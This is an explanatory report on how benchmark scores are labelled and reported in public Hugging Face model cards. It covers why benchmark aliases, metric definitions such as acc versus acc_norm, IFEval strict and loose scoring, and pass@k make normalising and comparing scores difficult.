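# Benchmark names and metrics in public model cards: what normalisation can and cannot fix when scores are compared

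## How do scores get into a public model card?

A model card is the documentation page that a developer publishes with a machine-learning model. It describes what the model does, what data it was trained on and what its limits are, and it often reports the model's scores on standard tests. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and it has since become a convention on Hugging Face, a company whose website (the "hub") hosts models for anyone to download. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the site as the largest public hub for sharing models. Companies, universities and hobbyists all upload models there, and they report test results in different ways. One card may give a result on "ARC" as 64.59 where another gives "AI2 Reasoning Challenge" as 0.6459. To compare the two, a reader must first recognise that they are the same result on the same test.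 Software can do part of this work, which is usually called normalisation.

On the Hugging Face hub, a card is a text file named README.md. According to the official documentation page, *Model Cards*, the file has two parts with "overlapping information". The first is structured metadata in YAML, a plain notation for field names and values, placed between two lines of three hyphens. The second is free text in Markdown, a light markup for headings, links and tables. A score can appear in either part or both, and the format does not require the two to agree.

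### What a score consists of

Hugging Face's example of the metadata gives a score of 64.59 on ARC for Yi-34B, a language model from the Chinese company 01.AI. ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge) is a collection of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, published by the Allen Institute for AI. Readers can learn very little from the score alone, and most of this report is about the facts that must accompany it.

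The model is Yi-34B and the benchmark is ARC. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a way of scoring the answers. Many benchmarks have splits, which are named parts such as a subject, language or difficulty level. ARC has an Easy set and a much harder Challenge set, so it matters which one a score refers to. The benchmark's full name, "AI2 Reasoning Challenge", doesn't show which set was used, because "Challenge" there is part of the name of the whole benchmark.

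The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. For multiple-choice questions this is normally accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. The evaluation settings are everything else the testers chose for the run: the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's answers), the limit on output length, any tools the model could use, and the harness and its version. The harness is the software that sends test items to the model, reads its answers and computes the score. The note "25-Shot" on the Yi-34B score means that each prompt contained 25 solved questions before the one the model had to answer.

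*EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reporting, similarly recommends that developers name the benchmark and report the score with its metric and prompting configuration. It also recommends that they report zero-shot results, which come from prompts without worked examples, separately from other results.

It also helps to know who ran the test. A first-party result comes from the model's developer, and a third-party result comes from someone independent of them. The Yi-34B score is third-party because it comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking for which Hugging Face ran the tests. But Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* notes that scores in model cards, unlike those on leaderboards, often come from the model's author.

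### Tables in the README

The simplest way to report a score is to type it into a table in the free-text part of the card. Developers choose the rows, columns and benchmark names, and decide where to put the footnotes.

*ModelTables* (Dong, Zhong and Miller, 2025) collected tables from a January 2025 copy of the hub's model cards, which covered more than 1.1 million models. About 68% of the cards had any content, and roughly 17% of those had a table that a program could extract, or about 12% of all models. The share with a table of scores must be lower, because many of the extracted tables list training settings instead.

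The tables also differ in layout. Some have a column for each benchmark, while others cover a single benchmark and list several metrics in rows. Dong and colleagues made a second copy of each table with rows and columns swapped, so that a search could match one layout with the other. Their extraction software also had to handle merged cells, multi-level headers, notes attached to single cells, and cells containing the character Markdown uses to separate columns.

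Model cards can be ambiguous to human readers too. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, includes a comparison table with six columns of scores that the team took from public sources. The card for one of the models, made by the company Sarvam, lists its result on AIME 25, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, as "88.3 (96.7)" in a row labelled "AIME 25 (w/Tools)". It is unclear from the card whether the label applies to both numbers or only to one. The team took 96.7 to be the score with tools and entered 88.3 as the score without them. This is a sensible guess, since tools usually help, but a program that took the first number in the cell and applied the row label to it would have recorded 88.3 as a result with tools.

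### The model-index block

The other established place for a score is a section of the YAML metadata with the name "model-index". The idea comes from Papers with Code, a website that gathered results from research papers into leaderboards. Its version was a very loose format. According to model-index's *How it works*, every field except the model's name was optional, and authors could add any fields they liked. Hugging Face based its own block on that specification, partly so that results could go straight into the Papers with Code leaderboards. The hub reads the block and displays the results on the model's page. (Hugging Face has since introduced a simpler format, .eval_results.)

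Developers can write the block by hand or with Hugging Face's Python library, and many training libraries add metadata automatically when they upload a model. Outsiders can also use the Python library to propose a change to someone else's card for the owner to accept.

Hugging Face's version of the specification is stricter than the one it is based on. nd-crane's *Hugging Face Model Cards*, a copy of the specification, marks five fields as required and the rest as optional, and the Python library requires the same five. The table shows the main fields alongside the specification's example, a speech-recognition result, and the Yi-34B block, which Hugging Face prints only in part.

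| Field | Status | Example in the specification | Yi-34B block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | required | automatic-speech-recognition | text-generation |
| Dataset type | required | common_voice | ai2_arc |
| Dataset name | required | Common Voice (French) | ai2_arc |
| Dataset configuration | optional | fr | not given |
| Dataset split | optional | test | not given |
| Metric type | required | wer | AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot) |
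| Metric name | optional | Test WER | AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot) |
| Metric value | required | 20.90 | 64.59 |

In the speech example, every field is used as intended. The dataset type is an identifier that a program can look up, and the dataset name is a label for human readers. The metric type is "wer", for word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong.

In the Yi-34B block, the metric type is the benchmark's name with an evaluation setting in brackets, and accuracy, the likely metric, appears nowhere. A program that took the fields literally would record a metric called "AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot)", which no other benchmark uses. A plausible reason is that the format has no field for the number of worked examples, the prompt, the temperature, the tools or the harness. Its optional "arguments" fields cover only how to load the dataset and how to compute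 the metric. Anyone who wanted to record the number of examples had to use a field meant for something else, and the name was the most visible one.

Hugging Face's instructions ask authors to take identifiers from fixed lists. An earlier version of *Model Cards* told them to use the dataset, metric and language identifiers on three official pages. The current version mentions only datasets and languages, but the Python library's documentation still refers authors to the list of metrics.

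In practice the fields accept almost any text. One small card on Hugging Face, apparently a test file, has "any_dataset_name" as its dataset name and "metric_name" where the score should be. The card also includes Hugging Face's notice that the hub verifies a model-index's contents when an author uploads a README. If that check ran on this file, it covered the structure of the model-index but not whether the entries were meaningful.

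Even the value need not be a number. *Repository Cards*, the reference page for Hugging Face's Python library, gives the value the type "Any" and lists 0.9 or "20.0 ± 1.2" as examples. The second is a string, so a program has to split it before sorting by it, and a reader still has to find out whether the 1.2 is a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval.

The specification also has two optional fields that help separate first-party from third-party results. A "verified" flag indicates that Hugging Face's own evaluation service produced the result, and a source field lets an author name a source, as the Yi-34B block does.

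### How many cards there are

On 28 February 2026, Wu and colleagues counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the hub. A later snapshot that year, in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), contained 2,942,466. By that paper's figures, developers created about 100,000 repositories in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025.

Not every repository has a card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, August 2025) examined 1.86 million models and found cards for 1,247,149 of them, or 67.04%. This is close to the 68% in the January 2025 copy. If the share has held since then, the hub now has close to two million cards. The share used to be lower. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found cards for only 32,111 of 74,970 repositories, or 42.8%, though the repositories with cards drew 90.5% of all downloads.

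Most cards are short. The median in the 2025 count was about 238 words. The mean was about 436, raised by a few very long files, the longest of which had about 2.8 million words. Popular models have longer cards. Wu and colleagues narrowed their collection to 66,909 established models and found a median of 451 words among the most-downloaded tenth, compared with 234 among the bottom 80%. A card's named author may also have written little of it. Laufer and colleagues found that as developers fine-tune one another's models, the cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

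It is harder to say how many of these cards contain a score. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual inspection in which about 74% of models had no evaluation information. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 cards. The two teams probably looked at very different kinds of model, and neither figure should stand for the whole hub. It is safer to expect scores to be common on well-known models and rare on the many little-known ones.

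### Who relies on the comparison

Someone choosing from nearly three million models cannot test them all, so they use the published scores to draw up a shortlist. Erfan and colleagues note that users often turn to model documentation to judge whether a model is fit for reuse, further training, deployment or a governance review. *Model Hubs and Beyond* found only a weak correlation between how complete a model's card is and how well the model performs, so completeness is a poor substitute for the scores.

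Developers also rely on the cards when they compare a new model with its competitors. The *Rufus-Air* team looked first at each competitor's own card or technical report. It checked the scores more carefully than most readers will, using only those whose benchmark version matched its own and leaving out any reported without a version, even by the model's developer.

Regulators have a similar problem with higher stakes. According to Mamirov and colleagues, regulators cannot reliably assess a model's safety without consistent reporting, and hospitals, schools and public agencies that use the models lack a clear view of how developers tested them. The 100 cards in their study used 947 different section names, including 52 for evaluation. An official comparing how well two models resist misuse therefore has to find the right section in each card and check that both developers ran the same test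 before comparing any numbers.

### Three meanings of "normalisation"

People use the word for three different operations on scores, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Name normalisation maps the different names (aliases) of a benchmark, metric or model to one fixed name, the canonical identifier. For example, "ARC", "ai2_arc" and "AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot)" might all become "arc", which moves their scores from three columns into one without changing the numbers. The mapping can lose information, however. In this example, "25-Shot" disappears unless the software stores it elsewhere.

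Converting units or metric definitions changes how a number is written but not the result it reports. An accuracy of 0.6459 becomes 64.59%, and an error rate of 35.41% becomes an accuracy of 64.59%. This step is necessary because Hugging Face's documentation gives accuracy as a fraction in two examples, 0.9 and 0.2662102282047272, while the Yi-34B score is a percentage. *League* (2025), which describes a system that uses language models to build leaderboards from research papers, includes an explicit instruction to the model not to put "50" and "0.5" in the same column. The conversion is simple arithmetic once the unit is known, but a card may not state the unit, and a bare 0.9 could mean 90% or, for a very weak model, 0.9%.

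Score rescaling commonly sets random guessing to 0 and a perfect result to 100. If *s* is the score in per cent and *c* is the score expected from guessing, the rescaled score is 100 × (*s* − *c*) / (100 − *c*). Nearly all ARC questions offer four answers, so guessing earns about 25%, and Yi-34B's 64.59 becomes 100 × 39.59 / 75, or about 52.8. The rescaled score is no longer the share of questions the model got right, so it cannot go in the same column as unrescaled scores, even if the benchmark's name matches exactly.

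## When do two benchmark names mean the same test?

Two benchmark names refer to the same test if the items and the scoring both match. Someone has to decide whether they do before software can map both names to one canonical identifier. Evaluation settings can change a score a great deal without making it a different test.

Developers misname benchmarks by using several names for one test, one name for several tests, or a name at the wrong level, such as a suite's average where a single benchmark belongs.

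### Several names for one test

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, a harder successor to MMLU. The software described in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) treats "MMLU-Pro", "mmlu pro" and "mmlu/pro" as one name. The project, which is separate from the similarly named *EvalCards*, gathers about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations into a common structure.

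These spellings differ only in capital letters and separators, so a simple rule can match them. But a benchmark usually also has a name in its original paper, an address for its dataset, and a short code, or slug, on a leaderboard. The hub page for Upstage's *Solar Open 2*, a language model from a South Korean company, lists the same score of 86.3 as "GPQA-Diamond" in the README table and as "Idavidrein/gpqa · Diamond" in the structured results, where "Idavidrein" is the account that uploaded the data. The same dataset can also have several addresses, because anyone can upload a copy. One record that Reuel and colleagues reproduce, from the AI company Writer, gives the source of the same test as "reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond".

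Spelling rules cannot match some other pairs of names. Moonshot AI's card for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, lists "Toolathlon", while the Qwen3.5-397B card from Alibaba's Qwen team lists "Tool Decathlon". A reader who knows neither name can compare the scores. Both cards give an older model, Kimi K2.5, a score of 27.8 in these rows. When two cards agree to the decimal place on a third model, probably one developer copied the other's figure or both copied a common source, and the labels refer to the same test. The same check links "MCPMark" to "MCP-Mark" (29.5 on both cards) and "Terminal-Bench 2.0" to "Terminal Bench 2" (50.8 on both).

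Matching scores for the same model suggest that two cards report the same test, but different scores do not prove that the tests differ. For the 2026 AIME mathematics contest, Moonshot AI's card gives Kimi K2.5 a score of 95.8, while Qwen's gives it 93.3.

Copying a result can also give its benchmark a new name. NVIDIA's documentation reprints Moonshot AI's results for Kimi K2.6 but lists "GPQA-Diamond" as "GPQA Diamond (Pass@1)", with the same score of 90.5. A program that collected both pages without matching the two names would count one result as two.

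### One name for several tests

GPQA is a set of 448 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 of them, chosen because experts agreed on the answer and most non-experts got it wrong. Developers of leading models mostly report Diamond scores, but some shorten the name to "GPQA". Qwen's card uses only the short name, but the 87.6 it lists for Kimi K2.5 is the score Moonshot AI reports for "GPQA-Diamond". Hugging Face's *HF Hub Benchmark Dashboard* (2026) also lists scores under "GPQA" that the developers' own cards label as Diamond. A reader who takes the short name literally could mistakenly compare these scores with results from all 448 questions.

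The confusion can also affect the description that accompanies a score. In the Writer record, Kimi-K2-Thinking scores 0.8434343434343434 on GPQA Diamond. Reuel and colleagues' software correctly identifies the test as GPQA Diamond but attaches a description of the 448-question set. The score does not match that description, because it equals 167 divided by 198, and no whole number of correct answers out of 448 gives the same figure. Most cards round their scores, and many average several runs, so this check rarely gives such a clear result.

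"MATH" is similarly ambiguous. It is the name of a dataset of competition problems with 5,000 in its test set, but people also use it for MATH-500, a subset of 500 of those test problems.

In these two cases the smaller test is part of the larger one, but the two tests known as "ARC" share only the name. One is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the other is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the label "ARC-AGI-2 semi-private", which specifies the version and the part of the data. The best score in its table is 79%. If that were shortened to "ARC: 79", it would look like a mediocre result on the science questions.

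Comparing spellings cannot reveal that two model cards use the same name for different tests. The evidence has to come from a footnote, a dataset address, the date of the card, or a score that another developer has labelled more carefully.

### Averages listed as benchmarks

HELM is a set of evaluations that researchers at Stanford run on many models. One of its suites, HELM Capabilities, combines the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, WildBench and Omni-MATH. Reuel and colleagues reproduce the suite's record for a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The record has six results in a single list, one for each of the five benchmarks and a sixth named "Mean score", with a value of 0.634. That name is in the same field as the benchmark names.

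A program that read the list literally would create a benchmark called "Mean score". If another suite used the same phrase for its own average, the program would put the two in one column, a false merge. An average over all of GPT-4o's results would also count the five benchmarks twice, once individually and once through their mean. Reuel and colleagues' software marks the entry as a summary, displays it under the suite and leaves it out of overall rankings and averages.

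Their own list of benchmarks similarly includes LLM-Stats, a website that collects scores from elsewhere and is not a benchmark. When the team used a language model to sort the benchmarks by subject from their names alone, the model interpreted "Stats" as statistics and put the site under mathematics and knowledge. The reviewers noted that LLM-Stats is "a leaderboard aggregator", but kept it in the list under "general".

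### The labels on five recent cards

The table gives the exact labels for three tests on the cards of five open-weight models released between February and July 2026. Three of these cards have already been mentioned. The other two are for V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *GLM-5.2-FP8*, a compressed version of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, some of which include images. HMMT is a mathematics tournament that Harvard and MIT students run every February and November. Five cards can illustrate how labels vary but are too few to show how common each labelling habit is.

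| Card | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | GPQA | HLE | not listed |
| Kimi K2.6 | GPQA-Diamond | HLE-Full | HMMT 2026 (Feb) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPQA Diamond (Pass@1) | HLE (Pass@1) | HMMT 2026 Feb (Pass@1) |
| GLM-5.2 | GPQA-Diamond | HLE | HMMT Feb. 2026 |
| Solar Open 2 | GPQA-Diamond | HLE (w/o tools) | HMMT2602 |

The HMMT labels look the most varied but are the easiest to interpret, because all four give the year and month ("2602" is February 2026). Qwen's card has a row called "HMMT Feb 25", which is the previous year's contest and has different problems. A program that ignored numbers would merge it with the rest.

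HLE is worse, because the labels look nearly the same while the questions differ. Moonshot AI reports 34.7 for Kimi K2.6 on the full set and adds in a footnote that the model gets 36.4 on the text-only subset, which leaves out the questions with images. On Z.ai's card, according to its footnote, plain "HLE" means the text-only subset, and an asterisk marks scores from the full set. So GLM-5.2's 40.5 is a text-only score, while the 49.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 in the same row is from the full set. Qwen's card has no such note, but its "HLE" score for Kimi K2.5 is the one Moonshot AI gives for "HLE-Full", so Qwen's label apparently means the full set.

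DeepSeek's row seems to mix text-only and full-set scores. Its score of 36.4 for Kimi K2.6 is Moonshot AI's text-only figure, but its scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (40.0, 39.8 and 44.4) are the ones Moonshot AI lists for the full set. Kimi K2.6's scores on the two sets differ by 1.7 points, which is more than the 1.3 points separating DeepSeek's own score from Kimi's in that row, so the choice of set can affect a ranking.

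Qwen's card also has a separate row for HLE-Verified, a revised version of the exam. Qwen3.5-397B scores 28.7 on "HLE" and 37.6 on "HLE-Verified", so dropping "Verified" from the name would make the model's HLE score look almost nine points higher.

A developer's labels can also vary between its own cards. On the card for the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen labels the same two tests "GPQA Diamond" and "HLE w/ CoT". "CoT" stands for chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is hard to tell whether the plain "HLE" on the larger model's card involved the same procedure, and the two language tables share no model that would allow a check.

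Much of the difficulty comes from the text developers put in brackets after a benchmark's name. On Moonshot AI's card, this can be a metric ("DeepSearchQA (f1-score)"), a version ("LiveCodeBench (v6)"), a harness ("Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Terminus-2)") or a note about tools ("HLE-Full (w/ tools)"). The word "python" refers to a programming language, and so to a part of the benchmark, in "OJBench (python)", but to a tool the model could use in "MathVision (w/ python)". If software deletes all bracketed text, it loses the difference between part of a test and the whole, but if it keeps all of it, each setting is treated as a new benchmark.

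Dataset addresses can distinguish some benchmarks with similar names, such as the AI2 Reasoning Challenge and ARC-AGI. But they are too coarse to distinguish the variants of HLE. NVIDIA's list of results for GLM-5.2 gives "HLE" and "HLE (w/ Tools)" the same address, "cais/hle", though the scores are 40.5 and 54.7. The text-only subset has no address of its own in that list.

A model can also have two different scores under the same identifier, even when the identifier is correct. Z.ai reports two results for GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line: 81.0 with a harness called Terminus-2, and 82.7 with the best harness it tried. *Add Terminal-Bench 2.1 evaluation results*, a proposed change to the model's Hugging Face page, correctly records both under the identifier "terminalbench_2_1", since the test is the same. But a table with one cell for each model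 and benchmark has two candidates for that cell, and only the harness explains the difference between them.

### Five levels instead of one name

Most leaderboards and model cards store a result as a model, a benchmark and a score. Reuel and colleagues replace the benchmark's name with a path through five levels, so that a family, a suite and a subset no longer share a field. Their main example is the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH".

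| Level | Definition | Other examples | Path for the GPT-5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | related benchmarks that measure the same thing or share a method | SWE-bench, MMLU | MATH |
| Composite | a named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | one evaluation with a defined dataset and scoring method | GSM8K, MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
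| Split | a part of a benchmark | algebra problems, Python tasks | advanced-math |
| Metric | the scoring rule | pass@1, F1 | accuracy |

The original claim includes only the family. The composite level shows that the score comes from the collection of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and not from OpenAI. (Many benchmarks belong to no composite, so their paths skip this level.) The benchmark level identifies which MATH test GPT-5 took, the 500-item selection, where 0.994 is equivalent to 497 correct answers. The metric, accuracy, shows that the number is the share of problems solved.

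The split, "advanced-math", is less helpful because it is not one of MATH's seven subjects. It may be a general label for the whole selection, put at this level because the path had a place for it.

The path also leaves out the evaluation settings, which the project stores separately. Elsewhere in the paper, Reuel and colleagues give GPT-5's MATH-500 score from Artificial Analysis as 98.9%, not 99.4%, without explaining the difference. One possible reason is that Artificial Analysis tested the model at several levels of reasoning effort. Where necessary, the project averages an organisation's scores from different setups before comparing organisations. Whatever the cause, readers can't distinguish the two scores by the path alone.

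Assigning levels takes judgement, and the project's own output doesn't always follow its definitions. The software files GPQA Diamond as its own family, although it is related to GPQA. It puts HELM's MMLU-Pro score in a family called HELM, although the definitions make HELM Capabilities a composite and MMLU the family. The benchmark identifiers are correct in both cases, so the scores can still be matched with others from the same test. But someone searching by family could miss results that belong to that family.

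### How much of the problem is spelling?

Reuel and colleagues provide one small piece of evidence. Before they sorted their benchmarks by subject, they put every name in lower case, removed spaces, hyphens and underscores, and merged names that had become identical. They started with 555 entries, and the procedure collapsed only 15 pairs, such as "Omni-MATH" and "OmniMath". That is under 3% of the list. (The paper gives the final number as 635, which cannot be right if it started with 555. The other figures imply 540.)

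So simple spelling differences caused few of the duplicates in that list, but the list doesn't show how common they are in model cards. Of its 555 entries, 518 were keys from the project's database and 37 were display names. None was a raw label from a developer's table. The people and programs that turned the original sources into records had already chosen a key for each benchmark, which may have removed much of the variation.

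The team reports how many pairs the rule found but not how many duplicates remained, so nobody can calculate what share of the duplicates spelling accounts for. The rule would not have merged a pair like "Toolathlon" and "Tool Decathlon". Because it looks only for duplicates, it also could not find a single name used for two different tests.

The five cards give some idea of how the rule would work on raw labels. The table has 14 labels, 11 of them distinct, and all 11 remain distinct after the same clean-up. The remaining differences are in brackets, word order, abbreviations and missing words, which the rule doesn't change. A stronger rule that also removed "(Pass@1)" and all other punctuation would reduce the 11 to eight. It would correctly match DeepSeek's labels for GPQA Diamond and HMMT to those on other cards, but it would also give DeepSeek's mixed HLE row the same name as Z.ai's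 text-only scores and Qwen's apparently full-set ones.

Even the total number of benchmarks depends on such decisions. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) count 2,273 unique benchmarks in their public repository, from which the Evaluation Cards project takes its results. The project counts 635. Merging may explain part of the gap, but the repository's count also covers more data, with 22,235 models against the project's 5,816. Batzner and colleagues warn that comparison is unreliable when different, poorly specified settings share a benchmark's name. Their repository therefore gives every run its own identifier and keeps conflicting results side by side, so that later users can decide which ones belong together.

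## What does a metric label leave out?

Two scores on the same benchmark can measure different quantities, because a metric's name is usually too short to define it. The results table in Meta's card for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model released in July 2024, has a metrics column. Its entries include "acc", "acc_char", "em", "final_em", "em_maj1@1", "pass@1", "f1", "macro_avg" and "micro_avg", and the table defines none of them. In the row for IFEval, a test of instruction following, the metric is blank.

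### Unit and direction

Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the guide to its newer .eval_results format, has example entries with values of 20.90 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.412 on GPQA Diamond. The first is evidently a percentage and the second a fraction, but neither entry has a field for the unit. If two developers used these different formats for the same benchmark, a leaderboard sorted by value would put 20.90 above 0.412, although the second model answered about twice as many questions correctly.

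Treating values above 1 as percentages and the rest as fractions works for both examples, but it would turn a very weak model's 0.9% into 90%. Scores nearly that low occur. In Meta's table, the older Llama 3 8B Instruct gets 1.7 on a test of calling software interfaces.

The Writer record that Reuel and colleagues reproduce makes the scale clear by giving the unit as "proportion" and the range as 0 to 1. The range must be correct because their software flags two reports of the same result as divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. If scores of 41.2 and 40.2 had a range wrongly recorded as 0 to 1, the software would calculate the gap of one percentage point as 100% of the range and flag it. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and a range wrongly recorded as 0 to 100, a gap of 50 percentage points would be calculated as 0.5% of the range and not flagged.

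A metric label can also leave out whether higher or lower scores are better. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a toxicity metric where lower is better but poor as a pass rate on coding problems. Software can look up the direction for well-known metrics, such as accuracy, which should be high, or word error rate and perplexity, which should be low. For other metrics, it also needs the benchmark's name, because a high refusal rate, for example, is good on dangerous requests but bad on harmless ones.

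### Several rules with the name "accuracy"

On multiple-choice tests, a harness often computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, instead of having the model write an answer. It marks the question correct if the right option scores highest. Long options tend to be less probable because they contain more tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so whoever designs the test has to decide whether to correct for length.

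EleutherAI, the research group behind the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, sets out four rules in *Multiple Choice Normalization*. In the table, log P is the sum of the log-probabilities of an option's tokens.

| Rule | Score of each option | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised | log P(option given prompt) | EleutherAI's harness, as "acc" |
| Byte-normalised | log P(option given prompt) / bytes in the option | EleutherAI's harness, as "acc_norm" |
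| Token-normalised | log P(option given prompt) / tokens in the option | GPT-3, most tasks |
| Relative to no prompt | log P(option given prompt) − log P(option) | GPT-3, on ARC and two other tests |

The choice between "acc" and "acc_norm" can change which answer the harness takes to be the model's. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) prints an ARC question about which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system. Counting the leading space, the correct option, "breathing mask", is 15 bytes long, and the wrong option "lead apron" is 11. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model gives them log-probabilities of −12 and −11, and gives the other options much lower ones. Under "acc", the harness selects "lead apron" and marks the question wrong. Under "acc_norm", it divides each log-probability by the option's length in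 bytes, which gives −12/15 = −0.8 for "breathing mask" and −11/11 = −1.0 for "lead apron", so it selects "breathing mask" and marks the question right.

Neither rule is clearly fairer. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that the plain rule tends to penalise long answers and that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours them. The paper proposes another rule, "Bayesian accuracy", which uses an explicit assumption about typical answer length. If evaluators adopt it, readers will have to distinguish one more kind of accuracy.

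A harness can also avoid the length problem by listing the options under letters and scoring only the letter. Meta's "acc_char" probably means something like this, but the label alone isn't enough to confirm it.

When the model does write an answer, the usual metric is exact match ("em"), the share of answers that are identical to the reference answer, normally ignoring some differences in capitals and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit. If *p* is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and *r* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*). For the reference "New York City", the answer "New York" has *p* = 1 and *r* = 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8, although its exact match score is 0.

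The score on a benchmark with several subjects also depends on the type of average. A macro average is the mean of the subjects' scores, while a micro average is the total number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right in one subject and 450 of 900 in another has a macro average of 70% and a micro average of 54%. Meta's card uses the macro average for MMLU-Pro in its table of base models and the micro average in its table of instruction-tuned models.

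Chain of thought can matter even more. Meta lists MMLU twice for its instruction-tuned models, with the same metric, "macro_avg/acc", in both rows. Only the benchmark's name, "MMLU (CoT)", shows that in one of them the models reasoned before answering. Without chain of thought, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beats its predecessor by 69.4 to 68.5. With it, the scores are 73.0 and 65.3, so the improvement is either 0.9 points or 7.7. (The number of worked examples also differs, five in the first row and none in the second, so chain of thought may not explain the whole change.)

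Stanford's HELM puts the same information in the metric instead, as "COT correct". Reuel and colleagues sensibly keep this metric separate from accuracy, but software that compares HELM's results with Meta's has to check two places for "CoT".

### One set of answers, four scores

The same model answers can get different IFEval scores depending on how accuracy is counted. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". A prompt can contain several instructions. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that it followed.

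Each can be strict or loose. The strict version checks the response as the model wrote it. The loose version also checks seven edited copies, made by removing Markdown asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. An instruction counts as followed if any of the eight versions passes:

loose(response, instruction) = 1 if strict(version *t*, instruction) = 1 for at least one *t* from 1 to 8, and 0 otherwise.

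This rescues a response that fails only because it opens with "Sure, here it is:". But it can also pass a response that broke a word limit, if the text is short enough without its first line. For that reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Their results for GPT-4 were:

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | 76.89 | 79.30 |
| Instruction-level | 83.57 | 85.37 |

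The highest and lowest scores are 8.5 points apart. For PaLM 2 S, a weaker model from Google, scores ranged from 43.07 to 59.11, a gap of 16 points. Because the gap differs between models, no fixed correction can convert a score on one variant into a score on another.

Meta's card gives Llama 3.1 8B Instruct an IFEval score of 80.4 but leaves the metric blank. That score is above the prompt-level score for this version of GPT-4 but below its instruction-level score, so readers can't tell from the card which model did better.

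Other developers and researchers also use unclear labels. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) labels prompt-level strict accuracy as "accuracy" and explains this in an appendix. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) publishes the average of all four scores, which for GPT-4 would be 81.28 and match none of the four. It also writes "instance-level" where Zhou and colleagues write "instruction-level", although many readers would take an instance to be a whole prompt. HELM describes its metric as "Strict accuracy on IFEval". Reuel and colleagues' software can split a phrase like that into a metric and a benchmark, but it cannot determine whether the score is prompt-level or instruction-level. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, does separate strict from loose and prompt-level from instruction-level.

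### How many attempts the model had

Coding benchmarks popularised the label "pass@1", which means the chance that a single attempt solves a problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts solves the problem, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Majority voting grades only the most common of *k* answers.

To estimate these, testers usually collect more attempts than *k*. If a model made *n* attempts at a problem and *c* were correct, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, then:

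pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The benchmark's score is the average over all problems. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) credits the first formula to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that both estimates are right on average and notes that neither exists if a problem has fewer than *k* attempts.

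If a model solved a problem in three of ten attempts, its pass@1 is 30%, its pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%, and its pass^3 is 1/120, or about 0.8%. Using 30% as the chance of success on each attempt instead gives 66% for pass@3 and 2.7% for pass^3. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* shows that, on average, this shortcut makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high.

A published pass@1 score can't be converted to pass@k. Suppose two models each score 50%. One always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@3 is still 50%. The other has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so its pass@3 is 87.5%. Telling them apart requires the number of successes on each problem.

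Majority voting requires still more information, because the result also depends on the wrong answers. In the example above, the three correct answers win if the seven wrong ones are all different, but lose if the seven are all the same. The voting rules also matter. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) selects the answer with the most votes, even if it has no majority. It groups equivalent numerical answers, excludes unreadable ones, and breaks ties at random.

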